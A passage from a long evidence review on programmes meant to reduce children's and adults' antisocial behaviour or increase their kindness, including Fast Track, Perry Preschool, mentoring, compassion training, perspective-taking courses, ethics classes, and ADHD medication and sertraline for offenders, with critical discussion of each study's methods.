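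Families gain most when their children's behaviour is worst. *The effectiveness of the Incredible Years™ Parents and Babies Program* cites a meta-analysis of Incredible Years with an average effect of 0.27 SD across all raters. By parents' reports, the effect was 0.50 SD for children already in treatment, 0.20 for children with early signs of trouble and 0.13 for children chosen only because their families were at risk.

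Poverty, by contrast, seems to make little difference. Frances Gardner and colleagues obtained the original records of 1,799 families from 14 European trials of Incredible Years, which let them compare different kinds of family within the same trial. *Does Social and Economic Disadvantage Predict Lower Engagement with Parenting Interventions?* reports that they found poor families and ethnic minority families benefited as much as others. The child's behaviour is therefore a better guide than family income to how much a family will gain from parent training.

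### Fast Track

Parent training may help aggressive children a little. Fast Track, which began in the United States in 1991, added other kinds of help and continued for years. *Fast Track Intervention Effects and Mechanisms of Action Through Established Adulthood* (McCabe, Godwin and colleagues, 2024) reports that teachers screened 9,594 kindergarten children at 55 schools in poor, high-crime areas. Researchers combined the teachers' ratings with the parents' and recruited 891 of the highest-scoring children. They randomly assigned groups of schools to receive the programme or serve as controls.

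The 445 children in the programme schools could get help for ten years. Their parents had training groups and home visits. The children had reading tutors, "friendship groups" that taught social skills, and sessions that paired them with classmates. In most areas the whole class also had lessons on emotions and solving disputes. From the age of about 12, the programme held meetings on drugs, sex and jobs, and later made a plan for each teenager. In the first year, 96% of parents came to at least one group session, and 79% of those came to at least half.

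In the first eight years of school, children in the programme scored between 0.4 and 0.5 SD higher than the controls on an index of how they treated other people, and fewer were arrested as juveniles. At age 25, nearly a decade after the programme ended, 59% of them had a psychiatric, behavioural or substance problem, compared with 69% of the control group. This was one of the best long-term results in the field.

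Six years later the difference had gone. The table gives the unadjusted figures, with convictions counted over the whole of adult life.

| Outcome | Fast Track | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Any psychiatric, behavioural or substance problem, age 25 | 59% | 69% |
| The same, age 31 | 44% | 43% |
| Antisocial personality in the clinical range, age 31 | 12% | 9% |
| Never convicted of a violent crime by age 31 | 60% | 60% |
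| Never convicted of a drug crime by age 31 | 67% | 74% |
| In full-time work, age 31 | 45% | 50% |

McCabe and colleagues tested 28 outcomes at age 31. Only two differed significantly, and the control group did better on both: full-time work and avoiding a drug conviction. Chance alone would produce one or two such results in 28 tests, so they are weak evidence of harm. The researchers suspect that the control group caught up, since drinking, drug use and antisocial behaviour peak in early adulthood and then decline in most people. If they are right, Fast Track spared some participants several years of these problems but did not change their outcomes at 31.

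McCabe and colleagues put more weight on a different analysis. Fast Track improved children's social skills, and children with better social skills had fewer convictions and fewer problems at 31. Multiplying the two relationships gives an "indirect effect" of the programme, which was favourable for many outcomes, including 21% higher odds of never being convicted of a violent crime. But only the first relationship comes from random assignment. The second is a correlation, and children who get on well with others may do better as adults for reasons that a friendship group can't change. If the indirect benefit is real, some other part of Fast Track must have done roughly as much harm, because the overall effect was about zero. It seems more likely that the analysis overstates the benefit.

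Fast Track may benefit participants' children. Gorla, Rothenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The randomized controlled trial Fast Track multilevel intervention for children*, surveyed 374 trial participants who had children by age 34. In the control group, people whose parents had been violent to each other were more violent towards their own children, who in turn had more psychological problems. That chain was not statistically significant among people who had been through Fast Track. The finding would matter a great deal if it held up, but it depends on parents' reports of their own violence. The comparison also includes only people who became parents, and Fast Track participants were more likely to have children, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the two groups are alike.

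### Perry Preschool and the Nurse-Family Partnership

The best-known evidence that early help prevents crime is much older and comes from much smaller experiments. The Perry Preschool project enrolled 123 poor Black children with low IQ scores in Ypsilanti, Michigan, in the 1960s. Fifty-eight of them went to preschool on weekday mornings for one or two years, starting at age three or four, and a teacher visited each of their families at home every week. By age 40, 36% of the preschool group had been arrested five or more times, compared with 55% of the control group.

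Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval for that 19-percentage-point gap runs from about 2 to 36 points. The true effect could be trivial or very large. On a scale measure, a difference would have to be about 0.35 SD or more to be statistically significant in an experiment of this size.

Testing many outcomes also raises the risk of false positives. Researchers have followed the Perry children for decades and measured their schooling, earnings, health, marriages and arrests. If a programme did nothing and researchers tested 20 unrelated outcomes, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one significant result. Two reanalyses of Perry corrected for this and reached different conclusions. In 2008, Michael Anderson analysed Perry together with two similar experiments and found lasting benefits for girls but no significant ones for boys. In 2010, James Heckman and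 colleagues also corrected for departures from the original random assignment and found benefits for both sexes, including less crime among the men. Such disagreements are more likely because Perry included only 72 boys and 51 girls.

The Nurse-Family Partnership starts earlier still. Nurses visit first-time mothers at home during pregnancy and until the child is two, and advise them on health, baby care and their own plans. The first trial recruited 400 women in and around Elmira, New York, from 1978. David Olds and colleagues reported in 1998 that among 15-year-olds whose mothers had been poor and unmarried, the nurse-visited group averaged 0.20 arrests, compared with 0.45 in the comparison group. By age 19 the programme showed no effect on boys, who commit most of the crime, but 10% of the nurse-visited girls had been arrested, compared with 30% of the comparison girls.

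These results come from subgroups of a modest sample, and different subgroups benefited at the two ages. A larger trial in England, with 1,645 teenage mothers, found no effect by the child's second birthday on any of its four main outcomes, which were smoking in pregnancy, birth weight, further pregnancies and hospital visits. It therefore provides little evidence about crime. English mothers also already had midwives and health visitors, so the extra nurse may have had less to add than in Elmira.

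### Experiments that measured generosity, trust and honesty

All these trials mainly measured whether children did less harm. Kosse, Deckers and colleagues (2018), in *The Formation of Prosociality*, tested whether a programme could make children more generous. They recruited 590 children aged about eight in Bonn and Cologne whose parents were poor, less educated or single. They randomly chose 212 to be offered a mentor through the charity Balu und Du, and about three quarters of those got one. The mentors, mostly student volunteers, spent an afternoon a week with the child for up to a year, cooking, playing football, visiting the zoo or just talking. There was no moral curriculum. The programme cost about €1,000 per child.

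The researchers built an index of prosociality from how much the child gave away in dictator games played for toys, how much the child trusted other people, and how considerate the mother said the child was. The interviewers did not know who had been offered a mentor, and the mentors did not know what the researchers would measure. Soon after the programme, the children offered a mentor scored 0.27 SD higher than the controls, which closed the gap with a comparison group of better-off children. Two years later they were still 0.22 SD ahead of the controls.

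Generosity in the games rose significantly and the effect on trust was borderline (p = 0.05), but the mothers' ratings did not improve significantly (p = 0.27). Kosse and colleagues argue that mothers' reports are noisier than choices with real stakes. That may be so, but such games only weakly predict behaviour elsewhere, and everyday consideration is the outcome that matters most to other people. Trust is also an odd measure of prosociality, since a child can believe that strangers are reliable without being any kinder to them.

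The effect was largest for children whose mothers scored low on prosociality or spent little time talking and playing with them, which fits the idea that a mentor supplies something missing at home. Kosse and colleagues estimate that contact with a more prosocial adult explains about 40% of the effect, and more time in sociable activities another 20%. Both estimates depend on assumptions similar to those behind Fast Track's indirect effects.

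About four years after the mentoring ended, *Malleability of Preferences for Honesty* (Abeler, Falk and Kosse, 2021) tested whether the same children would lie for money. Each child silently predicted the roll of a die, rolled it in private and then reported whether the prediction had been right. A "yes" earned €2.50. Nobody could detect an individual lie, but if all the children were honest, only about one in six would say "yes". In the control group, 64.7% said "yes", compared with 53.5% of the children offered a mentor (p = 0.029).

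If *r* is the share who say "yes", and no child lies in order to lose money, then the share of wrong guessers who lied is (*r* − 1/6) ÷ (5/6). That gives 58% for the control group and 44% for the children offered a mentor. This is a remarkable change in behaviour when nobody can check, four years after a weekly afternoon with a student. But it comes from a single test of 394 children, about two thirds of the original sample, and the result was only borderline significant when Abeler and colleagues adjusted for the interviewer and the details of the draw. Even if the estimate is right, nearly half of the children who were offered a mentor and guessed wrong still lied.

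A later analysis, *Mentoring and Schooling Decisions* (Falk, Kosse and Pinger, 2025), found that the children assigned a mentor were 20% more likely to enter the academic track of secondary school.

Preschool seems to have a different effect. In *The Effect of Early Childhood Education on Social Preferences*, Cappelen, List and colleagues (2019) tested 302 children aged six to eight from an experiment in Chicago Heights, a poor suburb of Chicago. At age three or four, the children had been randomly assigned to one of three groups. One group got full-day preschool, and another was a control group. In the third, the parents got a course on teaching their children at home, with payments of up to $7,000 a year for attendance and results.

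Cappelen and colleagues use a formula to describe what a programme might change. Without its term for efficiency, the formula says that a child who keeps *y* coins gets satisfaction of *y* − β(*y* − *m*)², where *m* is the amount the child thinks it fair to keep and β is how much the child minds being unfair. Satisfaction is greatest when *y* = *m* + 1/(2β), so a child who cares a lot about fairness keeps little more than the fair share. A programme could make children less selfish by raising β, or it could change *m*, their idea of what is fair.

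Neither programme made the children less selfish. When they divided ten coins between themselves and another child, all three groups gave away about the same amount, on average 42%. The preschool did affect their idea of fairness. When they divided stickers between two other children, one of whom had earned more or been luckier, those who had been to preschool left 29% less inequality than the controls (p = 0.046). Among children whose parents took the course, 57% chose to give two other children six stickers and one rather than two each, preferring the larger but unequal total, compared with 42% of controls (p = 0.03). There were eight comparisons, across two programmes and four games, so p-values like these are suggestive at best.

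The Abecedarian Project, a preschool experiment in 1970s North Carolina, provides similar evidence. It gave poor children eight hours of care and teaching a day from infancy to age five. In *Early childhood investment impacts social decision-making four decades later*, Luo, Hétu and colleagues (2018) had 78 of the original 111 children play the ultimatum game at ages 39 to 45. In this game, rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing. Some participants received a run of offers that gave them more than half of $20. Adults from the control group rejected fewer than 5% of these offers, while those who had been to the preschool rejected 43%.

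The difference is very large, but only about 20 people in each group saw the generous offers. Luo and colleagues interpret the refusals as enforcing a norm of equality at one's own expense. They are hard to call kindness, because a player who refuses $12 also takes $8 away from someone who had just been generous. If the two preschool results are real, years of taking turns and sharing toys may teach children a rule about equal shares more than a concern for other people.

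### Lessons for whole schools

Social and emotional learning means lessons in recognising feelings, handling quarrels and making decisions, usually for every pupil in a class. Its popularity owes much to a 2011 meta-analysis by Joseph Durlak and colleagues of 213 studies with more than 270,000 pupils. According to *Understanding the Use of Social and Emotional Learning in Elementary Schools*, the meta-analysis found an effect of 0.57 SD on social and emotional skills but only 0.24 SD on relationships. The effect on skills partly reflects pupils learning the content of the lessons, which they may not apply. For example, a child can learn to name three ways of calming down for a test without using any of them in the playground.

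Christina Cipriano and colleagues updated the review in 2023 with 424 studies of 575,361 pupils. The average effect across all outcomes was 0.19 SD, and 0.17 SD in the longer term. The small difference between the two is encouraging, but only some studies follow pupils for long, and *Teachers' perceptions of the differential impacts* reports that effects are strongest in the first year.

In contrast, *Promoting Holistic Student Development Through Universal School-Based Social-Emotional Learning in China* (Lin, Huang and Shi, 2026) found an average effect of 0.56 SD across 52 Chinese studies. The larger effect may reflect better teaching in Chinese schools, or it may reflect weaker studies, which had about 270 pupils each, compared with about 1,360 in the international review, and mostly did not assign pupils at random. Lin and colleagues warn against expecting such results in ordinary schools.

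Large independent trials have mostly been disappointing. In the 2000s the US government tested seven programmes for building character and social skills in more than 80 primary schools. On average they did not improve behaviour or social competence. In Britain, the MYRIAD trial tested mindfulness, the practice of paying calm attention to one's thoughts and feelings, in 84 schools with about 8,400 pupils aged 11 to 13. Willem Kuyken and colleagues reported in 2022 that a year later it had improved depression, well-being, and social and behavioural problems no more than the schools' usual social and emotional lessons had. Pupils did little of their home practice, which alone could explain the result if repetition is what makes CBT work.

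MYRIAD's failure is consistent with the wider evidence. *Universal, school-based, interventions to improve emotional outcomes in children and young people* pooled 71 studies, including newer ones on mindfulness, and found that the programmes reduced anxiety by 0.09 SD and depression by 0.11 SD. These outcomes measure distress, but a lesson that barely affects how pupils feel is unlikely to do much for how they treat one another.

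### Which children gain

As with offenders, the children who behave best have the least room to improve, which helps to explain why programmes for whole classes have small average effects. A small average effect can also include a few large changes. *Effects of the Incredible Years parenting program on sibling conduct problems* found a small group of families in which two children went from severe behaviour problems to none of clinical concern.

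The mentoring trial suggests a further reason. Of two equally selfish children, the one with an attentive and generous parent may gain little from an afternoon a week with a generous student, because he already has such an adult at home. Nurses may likewise add little in a country that already has free health visitors. The most extreme case is that of children rescued from severely neglectful orphanages, who were given care they had lacked. Twin studies suggest that the ordinary differences between adequate homes have a much smaller effect.

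Programmes for high-risk children and families do not always help, however. The families using child protection services had lost their gains within a year. Fast Track helped some of the most aggressive children in some of the poorest schools in the country for ten years, but they showed no overall improvement at age 31. A boys' counselling programme that began in Massachusetts in the 1930s seems to have harmed its participants. The evidence supports expecting a moderate improvement for a few years, and possibly more, for a child in serious trouble or short of care, but an effect of about 0.2 SD at most for the average child in an average classroom.

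## Training empathy, compassion and moral reasoning

CBT and parent training can make people less violent without making them care more about others. Other methods try to increase that care directly. Meditation teachers ask their students to wish strangers well, schools ask children to imagine how a classmate feels, and philosophy lecturers argue about what people owe one another. Most trials of these methods measure how people feel or describe themselves, and only a few check how they behave.

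### Four different targets

Singer (2025), in *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, separates three abilities that people often treat as one. Empathy means sharing another person's feeling while knowing that it came from them. Compassion means feeling concern for someone and wanting them to be better off, without necessarily feeling what they feel. Perspective-taking means working out what someone thinks, wants or feels, which doesn't require warmth. Training can also target moral reasoning, which means working out what we owe to others, including people we feel nothing for. A nurse might wince at a patient's pain, want to relieve it, guess that he is playing it down, and still conclude that the woman in the next bed needs her more.

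People can have one of these abilities without the others. Singer reports that people who readily share others' feelings are not especially good at working out what others are thinking. People with psychopathy, a condition marked by callousness, can usually work out what others are thinking but are less inclined to share their feelings. Perspective-taking is useful for deceiving people as well as for helping them.

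More empathy can also make people more distressed. In one experiment that Singer describes, volunteers trained first in empathy and then in compassion. Videos of people suffering upset them more after the empathy training. After the compassion training, their distress fell back to its starting level and they reported more warm feelings. Singer's explanation is that strong empathy can turn into empathic distress, in which observers feel the other person's suffering as their own burden and want to get away from it. On this view, people who want to help more should practise compassion.

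### Empathy courses and compassion meditation

Empathy courses usually teach people to listen, recognise feelings and respond to them, often through role-play. *The Efficacy of Empathy Training* pooled 18 randomised trials with 1,018 participants and found an effect of 0.63 SD, or 0.51 SD after a correction for missing null results. That is large for this field, but the trials averaged only 57 people each and measured empathy rather than prosocial behaviour. A medical student who has learned to say "that must be frightening" will score higher on many empathy tests even if she doesn't treat anyone better.

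In compassion or loving-kindness meditation, people sit quietly and wish well to themselves, then to someone they love, then to strangers and eventually to everyone. *The limited prosocial effects of meditation* (Kreplin, Farias and Brazil, 2018) reviewed 22 randomised trials of this and other kinds of meditation, including mindfulness, with 1,685 healthy adults, and pooled the results of 16 trials. Taking a course had a correlation of 0.37 with scoring higher on compassion, equivalent to about 0.8 SD. The correlations for aggression and prejudice were both 0.11, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

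Kreplin and colleagues then split the compassion results by type of control group and by who taught the course. The effect was significant when the control group was on a waiting list, but not when it did something else, such as watching a nature video. It was also significant when one of the study's authors taught the course, but not when an outsider or a recording did. Kreplin and colleagues conclude in their abstract that compassion increased only under the two conditions where the effect was significant.

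These trials don't show that weak control groups inflated the effect, although there were too few good trials to rule it out. The correlation was 0.37 in trials with active control groups and 0.36 in those with waiting lists. The result for active control groups missed significance because it was less precise, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.78. Who taught the training seems to have mattered more. The correlation was 0.42 when authors taught it and 0.26 when other people did, but that difference was not significant either. If the difference is real, authors may teach with more conviction, or they may reveal which answers they hope to hear.

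More worryingly, several of the trials used a self-compassion questionnaire as their main outcome, and someone can become kinder to herself without doing anything for anyone else. Kreplin and colleagues rated 61% of the trials as weak and none as strong. In one paper, the researchers called a p-value of 0.069 marginally significant when it favoured meditation. On the next page they called the same value non-significant, because this time they had hoped to find no difference.

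Newer evidence hasn't settled whether compassion training works. *The effects of loving-kindness interventions on positive and negative mental health outcomes* (2024) pooled 23 randomised trials and found that the courses increased compassion compared with passive control groups, but not significantly compared with active ones. *Boosting Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice* tested app-based training and found that self-compassion rose by 0.30 to 0.44 SD and compassion for others by 0.24 to 0.35 SD, but perspective-taking did not change.

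*Getting closer* did find that compassion training made people feel closer to someone they disliked, even though the exercises never dealt with that person. Each participant chose the person beforehand from people they knew. The trial compared compassion training with two active controls, Italian lessons and training in reinterpreting upsetting events. The result doesn't show whether participants treated the person any better.

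### The ReSource project

The ReSource project in Germany compared three kinds of training on a much larger scale. One three-month module taught attention to the present moment and the body. Another taught care, gratitude and compassion, and the third taught people to understand their own minds and other people's. Each module began with a three-day retreat and continued with a weekly class and about half an hour of daily practice. *Distinct mental trainings differentially affect altruistically motivated, norm motivated, and self-reported prosocial behaviour* (Böckler, Tusche and colleagues, 2018) reports results for 332 adults, 90 of whom had no training. Two groups took all three modules in different orders, and a third took only the compassion module.

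The researchers measured altruism mostly by how people used real money. Participants shared it with strangers, gave it to charities, and played a computer game in which they could spend their own resources to help another player. The measure also included some hypothetical choices. Only the compassion module significantly increased altruism, by 0.20 SD compared with the same people's earlier scores and by 0.30 SD compared with the change in the untrained group. An effect of 0.30 SD means that a randomly chosen person from the module had about a 58% chance of improving more than a randomly chosen untrained person.

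That is a modest effect for three months of daily practice, and it may not be entirely due to the compassion exercises. The control group had no retreats, classes or teachers, so some of the effect could come from attention and company. Böckler and colleagues tested each module mainly against no training, so finding an effect for one module but not the other two does not prove that it worked better than they did. But the altruism measure is much better than most in this literature, and the result fits Singer's view that caring is a separate skill that people can practise.

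Participants' self-reports changed differently. On questionnaires, they rated themselves as more helpful and considerate after every module, including the one that taught only attention. Their scores were 0.23 SD above the starting level after three months and 0.64 SD above it after nine. The people who reported the largest gains were no more likely than others to have become more generous in the tasks (the correlation was −0.02). Böckler and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have given the answers that seemed desirable. If the trial had relied on questionnaires, all three modules would have appeared to work, and many of the trials in the meta-analyses above did rely on them.

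### Perspective-taking and prejudice

Turkey has taken in millions of refugees from the Syrian civil war, and fights between local and refugee children became a serious problem in some schools. *Building Social Cohesion in Ethnically Mixed Schools* (Alan, Baysan and colleagues, 2021) tested a perspective-taking course in 80 primary schools in the south-east, with more than 6,500 children, 16% of them refugees. In 40 randomly chosen schools, teachers spent three hours a week on the course for most of a school year. Control schools used the same hours for topics such as hygiene, art and games. The course never mentioned ethnicity. In one of its cartoons, a child runs after a ball, falls and hurts his knees, and then something similar happens to another child.

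School staff logged serious violent incidents by children from the study classes over ten school days near the end of the year. Control schools averaged 1.88 incidents each, and the programme reduced this by 1.21, or 64%. Children in the programme schools were 7 percentage points more likely to give some of their tokens to an anonymous child elsewhere, and 10 points more likely when they knew the child was a refugee. Programme schools also had more friendships and offers of help between children of different ethnicities.

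A fall of 64% is much larger than most effects in this field, and other measures of behaviour in the same trial don't match it. Children reported being bullied about as often as before, and teachers gave them no better marks for conduct. Alan and colleagues suggest that the course prevented serious fights but made everyone quicker to notice minor unkindness. This is plausible, and they had raised the possibility before seeing the results. Alternatively, staff who knew their school was in the programme may have recorded fewer of the incidents that occurred. Nearly half of the estimated fall across whole schools came from classes that had not taken the course, which could mean that better behaviour spread between classes or that staff changed how they recorded incidents.

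Alan and Kubilay (2022), in *Impersonal Trust in a Just and Unjust World*, retested 51% of the children about two and a half years later, after a long school closure during the Covid-19 pandemic. The gains in trusting strangers and in repaying their trust had partly faded, though the treated children still expected better of other people than the control group did. A programme that makes some people more trusting can leave them worse off if nobody else changes. In the original games, the treated children's optimism led them to send more tokens to strangers from schools without the programme, but they got back less than they expected and ended up with less than the control group.

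In 2021 Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Roni Porat, Chelsey Clark and Donald Green reviewed 418 experiments on reducing prejudice, published between 2007 and 2019. About three quarters tested brief, cheap methods, such as reading a story or imagining a conversation with someone from another group. The most common approach was to get people to consider what others think and feel. Few studies measured behaviour or followed people for long, and there were signs that smaller studies tended to report larger effects.

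The better experiments show that lasting change is possible, within limits. In 2016 David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported that a ten-minute doorstep conversation, in which Miami voters recalled being judged for being different, improved attitudes to transgender people, as measured by surveys, for at least three months. Salma Mousa measured behaviour in an experiment published in 2020, which put Iraqi Christians displaced by Islamic State into amateur football teams, some with Muslim teammates and some without. Those with Muslim teammates were more likely to be training with Muslims six months later, but no more likely to visit a restaurant in mainly Muslim Mosul. They had become friendlier to Muslims within football, but it is unclear whether they felt differently about Muslims in general.

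### Moral argument

Discussing moral dilemmas improves people's scores on tests of moral reasoning. Andre Schlaefli, James Rest and Stephen Thoma reviewed 55 studies in 1985 and found an effect of about 0.4 SD. These tests measure how people justify a choice, and people can learn to give better reasons without changing what they do.

In a study published in 2020, Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a video, and spent 50 minutes discussing the topic in a small group. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. To measure behaviour, they obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. The share of meals containing meat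 fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

This is good evidence that a class can change conduct, because the receipts don't depend on what students wanted the researchers to believe. It doesn't show that the argument caused the change, since the video may have disgusted some students and others may have followed their classmates. A change in diet can also last. Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Bustamante randomly assigned about 200 students to hear a talk on how meat harms the climate and health, or a talk on something else. Over the next three years, the first group chose meat less often by 5 to 6 percentage points, and the effect showed no sign of fading.

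Evidence from ethics professors, who spend their careers on moral argument, suggests that it does not generally improve behaviour. In a 2014 study, Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared them with other philosophers and with professors in other fields on voting, phoning their mothers, answering students' emails, giving to charity, donating blood and several other matters. The ethicists did not behave clearly better on any of these, though they had stricter opinions on some. For example, 60% of them thought it wrong to eat mammals regularly, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy, but 37% had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, which was not significantly different from the share in the other groups. An earlier study by Schwitzgebel found that obscure ethics books, of the kind that mainly specialists borrow, were about 50% more likely to be missing from libraries than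 similar philosophy books on other subjects.

Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner's 2019 study of 417 professors in German-speaking countries found much the same, except that the ethicists there did report eating less meat. None of these comparisons is an experiment, so they can't rule out that studying ethics helps. People who find it hard to behave well may be drawn to ethics, and studying it could have helped them without making them better than average. Schwitzgebel thinks that most people aim to be about as good as those around them, and that ethicists use their knowledge to revise their opinions but not their standard of conduct. The students may have changed because they met a new argument about something easy to change, in a group where others were changing too.

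### Would more empathy make people behave better?

Empathy is only weakly linked to good behaviour. In 2014 David Vachon, Donald Lynam and Jarrod Johnson pooled studies of empathy and aggression and found a correlation of −0.11, so empathy explained about 1% of the variation in aggression. Questionnaires may measure empathy poorly, but even if the true correlation is twice as strong, a course that raised empathy by half a standard deviation could be expected to reduce aggression by only about 0.1 standard deviations.

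Empathy can also lead people to treat others unfairly. In an experiment published by Daniel Batson and colleagues in 1995, participants heard an interview with Sheri, a girl waiting for a treatment that would ease her terminal illness. They heard nothing from the other children on the waiting list, but could move Sheri ahead of some who were sicker or had waited longer. About three quarters of those asked to imagine how Sheri felt moved her up, compared with about a third of those asked to stay objective.

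Critics such as the psychologist Paul Bloom argue that people normally feel more empathy for family and those who resemble them than for others, and more for one child with a name and a photograph than for a thousand without. Bloom would rather people relied on reasoning and a more detached kind of compassion. To investigate this dispute, *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared 176 ordinary adults with two groups who make large sacrifices to help strangers: 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger, and 119 effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations). The effective altruists gave away 15.5% of their income on average and the organ donors 10.5%.

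Organ donors scored higher than ordinary adults on empathy. Effective altruists scored higher than ordinary adults on reasoning tests and were, if anything, worse at recognising emotions in written statements. But within each group, the more empathic members tended to be more impartial on at least some of the measures. Among ordinary adults, those with more empathy shared more money with people they were not close to and gave more of their income to charity. Better reasoners tended to choose more effective charities in the two altruistic groups, but they did not generally give more. In an analysis that included empathy, reasoning and their interaction, better reasoners made smaller donations among both effective altruists and ordinary adults.

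Law and colleagues conclude that arguments against empathy may be misguided, but their measure of empathy makes this hard to judge. It combined a questionnaire on concern for others, low scores on psychopathy, and the ability to identify one's own feelings. Most of that is closer to compassion than to the shared feeling that Bloom objects to. They also included a scale of empathy for people outside one's own group, but left it out of the combined measure because it did not fit well with the rest. And because they did not change anyone's empathy, their results cannot show that training empathy would make people fairer. Training could make people more generous but leave them just as likely to move Sheri up the list.

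## Drugs and brain stimulation

Therapy, parenting courses and compassion training require weeks or months of practice, which many people skip. Taking a pill or receiving an electric current takes less effort and can work within hours. Doctors already prescribe drugs that affect how people treat one another, usually for other reasons, and researchers have tested several of these drugs on offenders. How useful these treatments are depends on how precisely they change behaviour and whether the change lasts after treatment ends.

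### ADHD medication and crime

People with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) find it hard to concentrate and resist impulses, and they commit more crime than average. Doctors usually treat ADHD with stimulants, chiefly methylphenidate. These drugs raise levels of the signalling chemicals dopamine and noradrenaline, including in frontal brain areas involved in planning and self-restraint. Slowing impulsive reactions may prevent some violence, such as punching someone over an insult.

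In 2012 Paul Lichtenstein and colleagues used Swedish national records to follow 25,656 people with ADHD over four years. People who take medication differ in many ways from those who don't, so the researchers compared each person's crime rate on medication with their rate off it. During medicated periods, the rate was 32% lower for men and 41% lower for women. Genes and upbringing can't explain this, because they stay the same throughout, but other changes in a person's life could. For example, someone with a job and a settled home might start drinking, and the drinking might lead him to quit his job, stop collecting his prescriptions and commit crimes.

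Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ADHD drug treatment and risk of suicidal behaviours, substance misuse, accidental injuries*, followed 148,581 Swedes from the day they were diagnosed with ADHD. To imitate a trial, they compared people who started medication within three months and stayed on it with people who did not start, and weighted the data to balance the groups on factors such as age, education, other illnesses and earlier convictions. Over two years, the rate of first convictions after diagnosis was 13% lower with medication (65 per 1,000 people a year against 76), and the rate of all convictions, including repeat ones, was 25% lower. The researchers also checked type 1 diabetes, which the drugs should not affect, and found no significant difference. People who already had a criminal record benefited more than people who did not.

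A Norwegian study by Tarjei Widding-Havneraas and colleagues comes closer to random assignment. Some clinics prescribe much more readily than others, so whether a borderline patient gets medication depends partly on which clinic he attends. For every 14 such patients who received medication, about one fewer faced a charge related to violence, and for every eight, one fewer faced a public-order charge. The researchers found no evidence of an effect on drug, traffic, sexual or property offences. This mostly fits a drug that reduces impulsiveness, since people plan burglaries more often than fights, although one might have expected traffic offences to fall too.

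The benefit seems to depend on who gets the drug. In *Increased Prescribing of Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder Medication and Real-World Outcomes Over Time* (2025), Li, Coghill and colleagues repeated the on-and-off comparison for 2006 to 2020, when prescribing in Sweden rose about fivefold among children and more than tenfold among adults. Crime was 27% lower during medicated periods in the first five years and 16% lower in the last five. Li and colleagues suspect the effect shrank because doctors were treating milder cases. But when they matched the later patients to the earlier ones by age and sex, the decline mostly disappeared, so some of it may reflect the growing number of women and older patients.

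Asherson, Johansson and colleagues (2023) found much less encouraging results in *Randomised controlled trial of the short-term effects of osmotic-release oral system methylphenidate*. They gave 200 British prisoners aged 16 to 25 either methylphenidate or a placebo for eight weeks. The drug reduced ADHD symptoms by only 0.06 SD more than the placebo and had no significant effect on aggression or rule-breaking. An earlier Swedish trial with 30 prisoners had reported a 2.1 SD effect on symptoms, an extreme example of the large effects that small trials can produce.

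The British prisoners took less than half of their prescribed methylphenidate because they often didn't go to the pharmacy. Nearly all had used illegal drugs and three quarters met the criteria for antisocial personality disorder, so their restlessness may have had causes that stimulants don't treat. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the drug reduces crime among people who take it reliably. Few trials have tested this. *A Remedy for Crime?* reviewed five reports on ADHD medication in prisons and found only one that covered reoffending, with 25 participants.

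Stimulants probably prevent some crime among people with ADHD, though probably less than the 2012 figures suggested. The benefit probably ends soon after treatment stops. A dose wears off within a day, and the differences between periods on and off medication would have been smaller if people had kept the full benefit after stopping.

### Sertraline for impulsive violence

Violent and impulsive people tend to have low levels of a breakdown product of serotonin in their spinal fluid. This suggested that raising serotonin might calm them, and common antidepressants such as sertraline and fluoxetine raise it. In 2009 Emil Coccaro and colleagues reported that fluoxetine reduced aggression and irritability in a 12-week trial with 100 people who had repeated outbursts of rage.

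Butler, Akpanekpo and colleagues (2025), in *Sertraline to reduce recidivism in impulsive violent offenders (ReINVEST)*, tested whether sertraline would prevent crime. They recruited men in New South Wales, Australia, who had at least two convictions for violence and scored high on an impulsiveness questionnaire. Everyone first took sertraline for four weeks, so that those who could not tolerate it or lost interest could leave. The researchers then randomly assigned the remaining 630 men to a year of sertraline or placebo and looked up their convictions in state records.

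| Convicted of an offence committed within | Sertraline | Placebo | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months: violence | 22.6% | 22.5% | 1.00 (0.75 to 1.34) |
| 12 months: domestic violence | 19.1% | 24.8% | 0.77 (0.57 to 1.04) |
| 24 months: violence | 34.5% | 33.4% | 1.03 (0.83 to 1.28) |
| 24 months: domestic violence | 28.2% | 35.7% | 0.79 (0.63 to 0.99) |

The first row was the main outcome, and the two groups' results were almost identical. The domestic violence result is more promising, but the researchers decided to look at 24 months only after the trial, and the p-value was 0.045. They suggest that sertraline dampens the strong emotions behind many attacks on partners. This is possible, but their domestic violence category also includes damaging property and breaching protective orders, and only about half of the offences in it also counted as violent.

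Adherence was even worse than in the British prisons. After ten weeks, 58% of the men were taking the tablets at least five days a week, and after a year about a quarter were. The trial is therefore good evidence that offering sertraline to such men does little to prevent violence in general, but weaker evidence about the drug itself. Any benefit may also end when treatment stops. One analysis followed men who had no domestic violence conviction in the first year. Among those who stayed in the trial beyond that year, 7.8% of the sertraline group and 13.8% of the placebo group had such a conviction in the second year. Among those who had dropped out, the rates were 13.7% and 14.9%. But the men chose whether to stay, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

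The placebo group also shows why earlier results looked so good. In a small pilot study without a placebo, men became less impulsive, angry and assaultive over three months of sertraline. In the full trial, fewer than half of the men completed the impulsiveness questionnaire, and among those who did, average scores fell by 18 points on sertraline and 19 on placebo. Both groups had regular contact with nurses and could see psychologists, who also helped them find housing and welfare. This support may have done some good. Some of the men would probably have calmed down anyway, as the untreated men in Liberia did.

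### Omega-3 supplements

Omega-3 fatty acids, which people get mainly from oily fish, form part of the membranes of brain cells. One of them is especially concentrated in the prefrontal cortex, which helps control impulses. Adrian Raine, a criminologist who has studied the brains of violent offenders, has long argued that supplements could therefore reduce antisocial behaviour.

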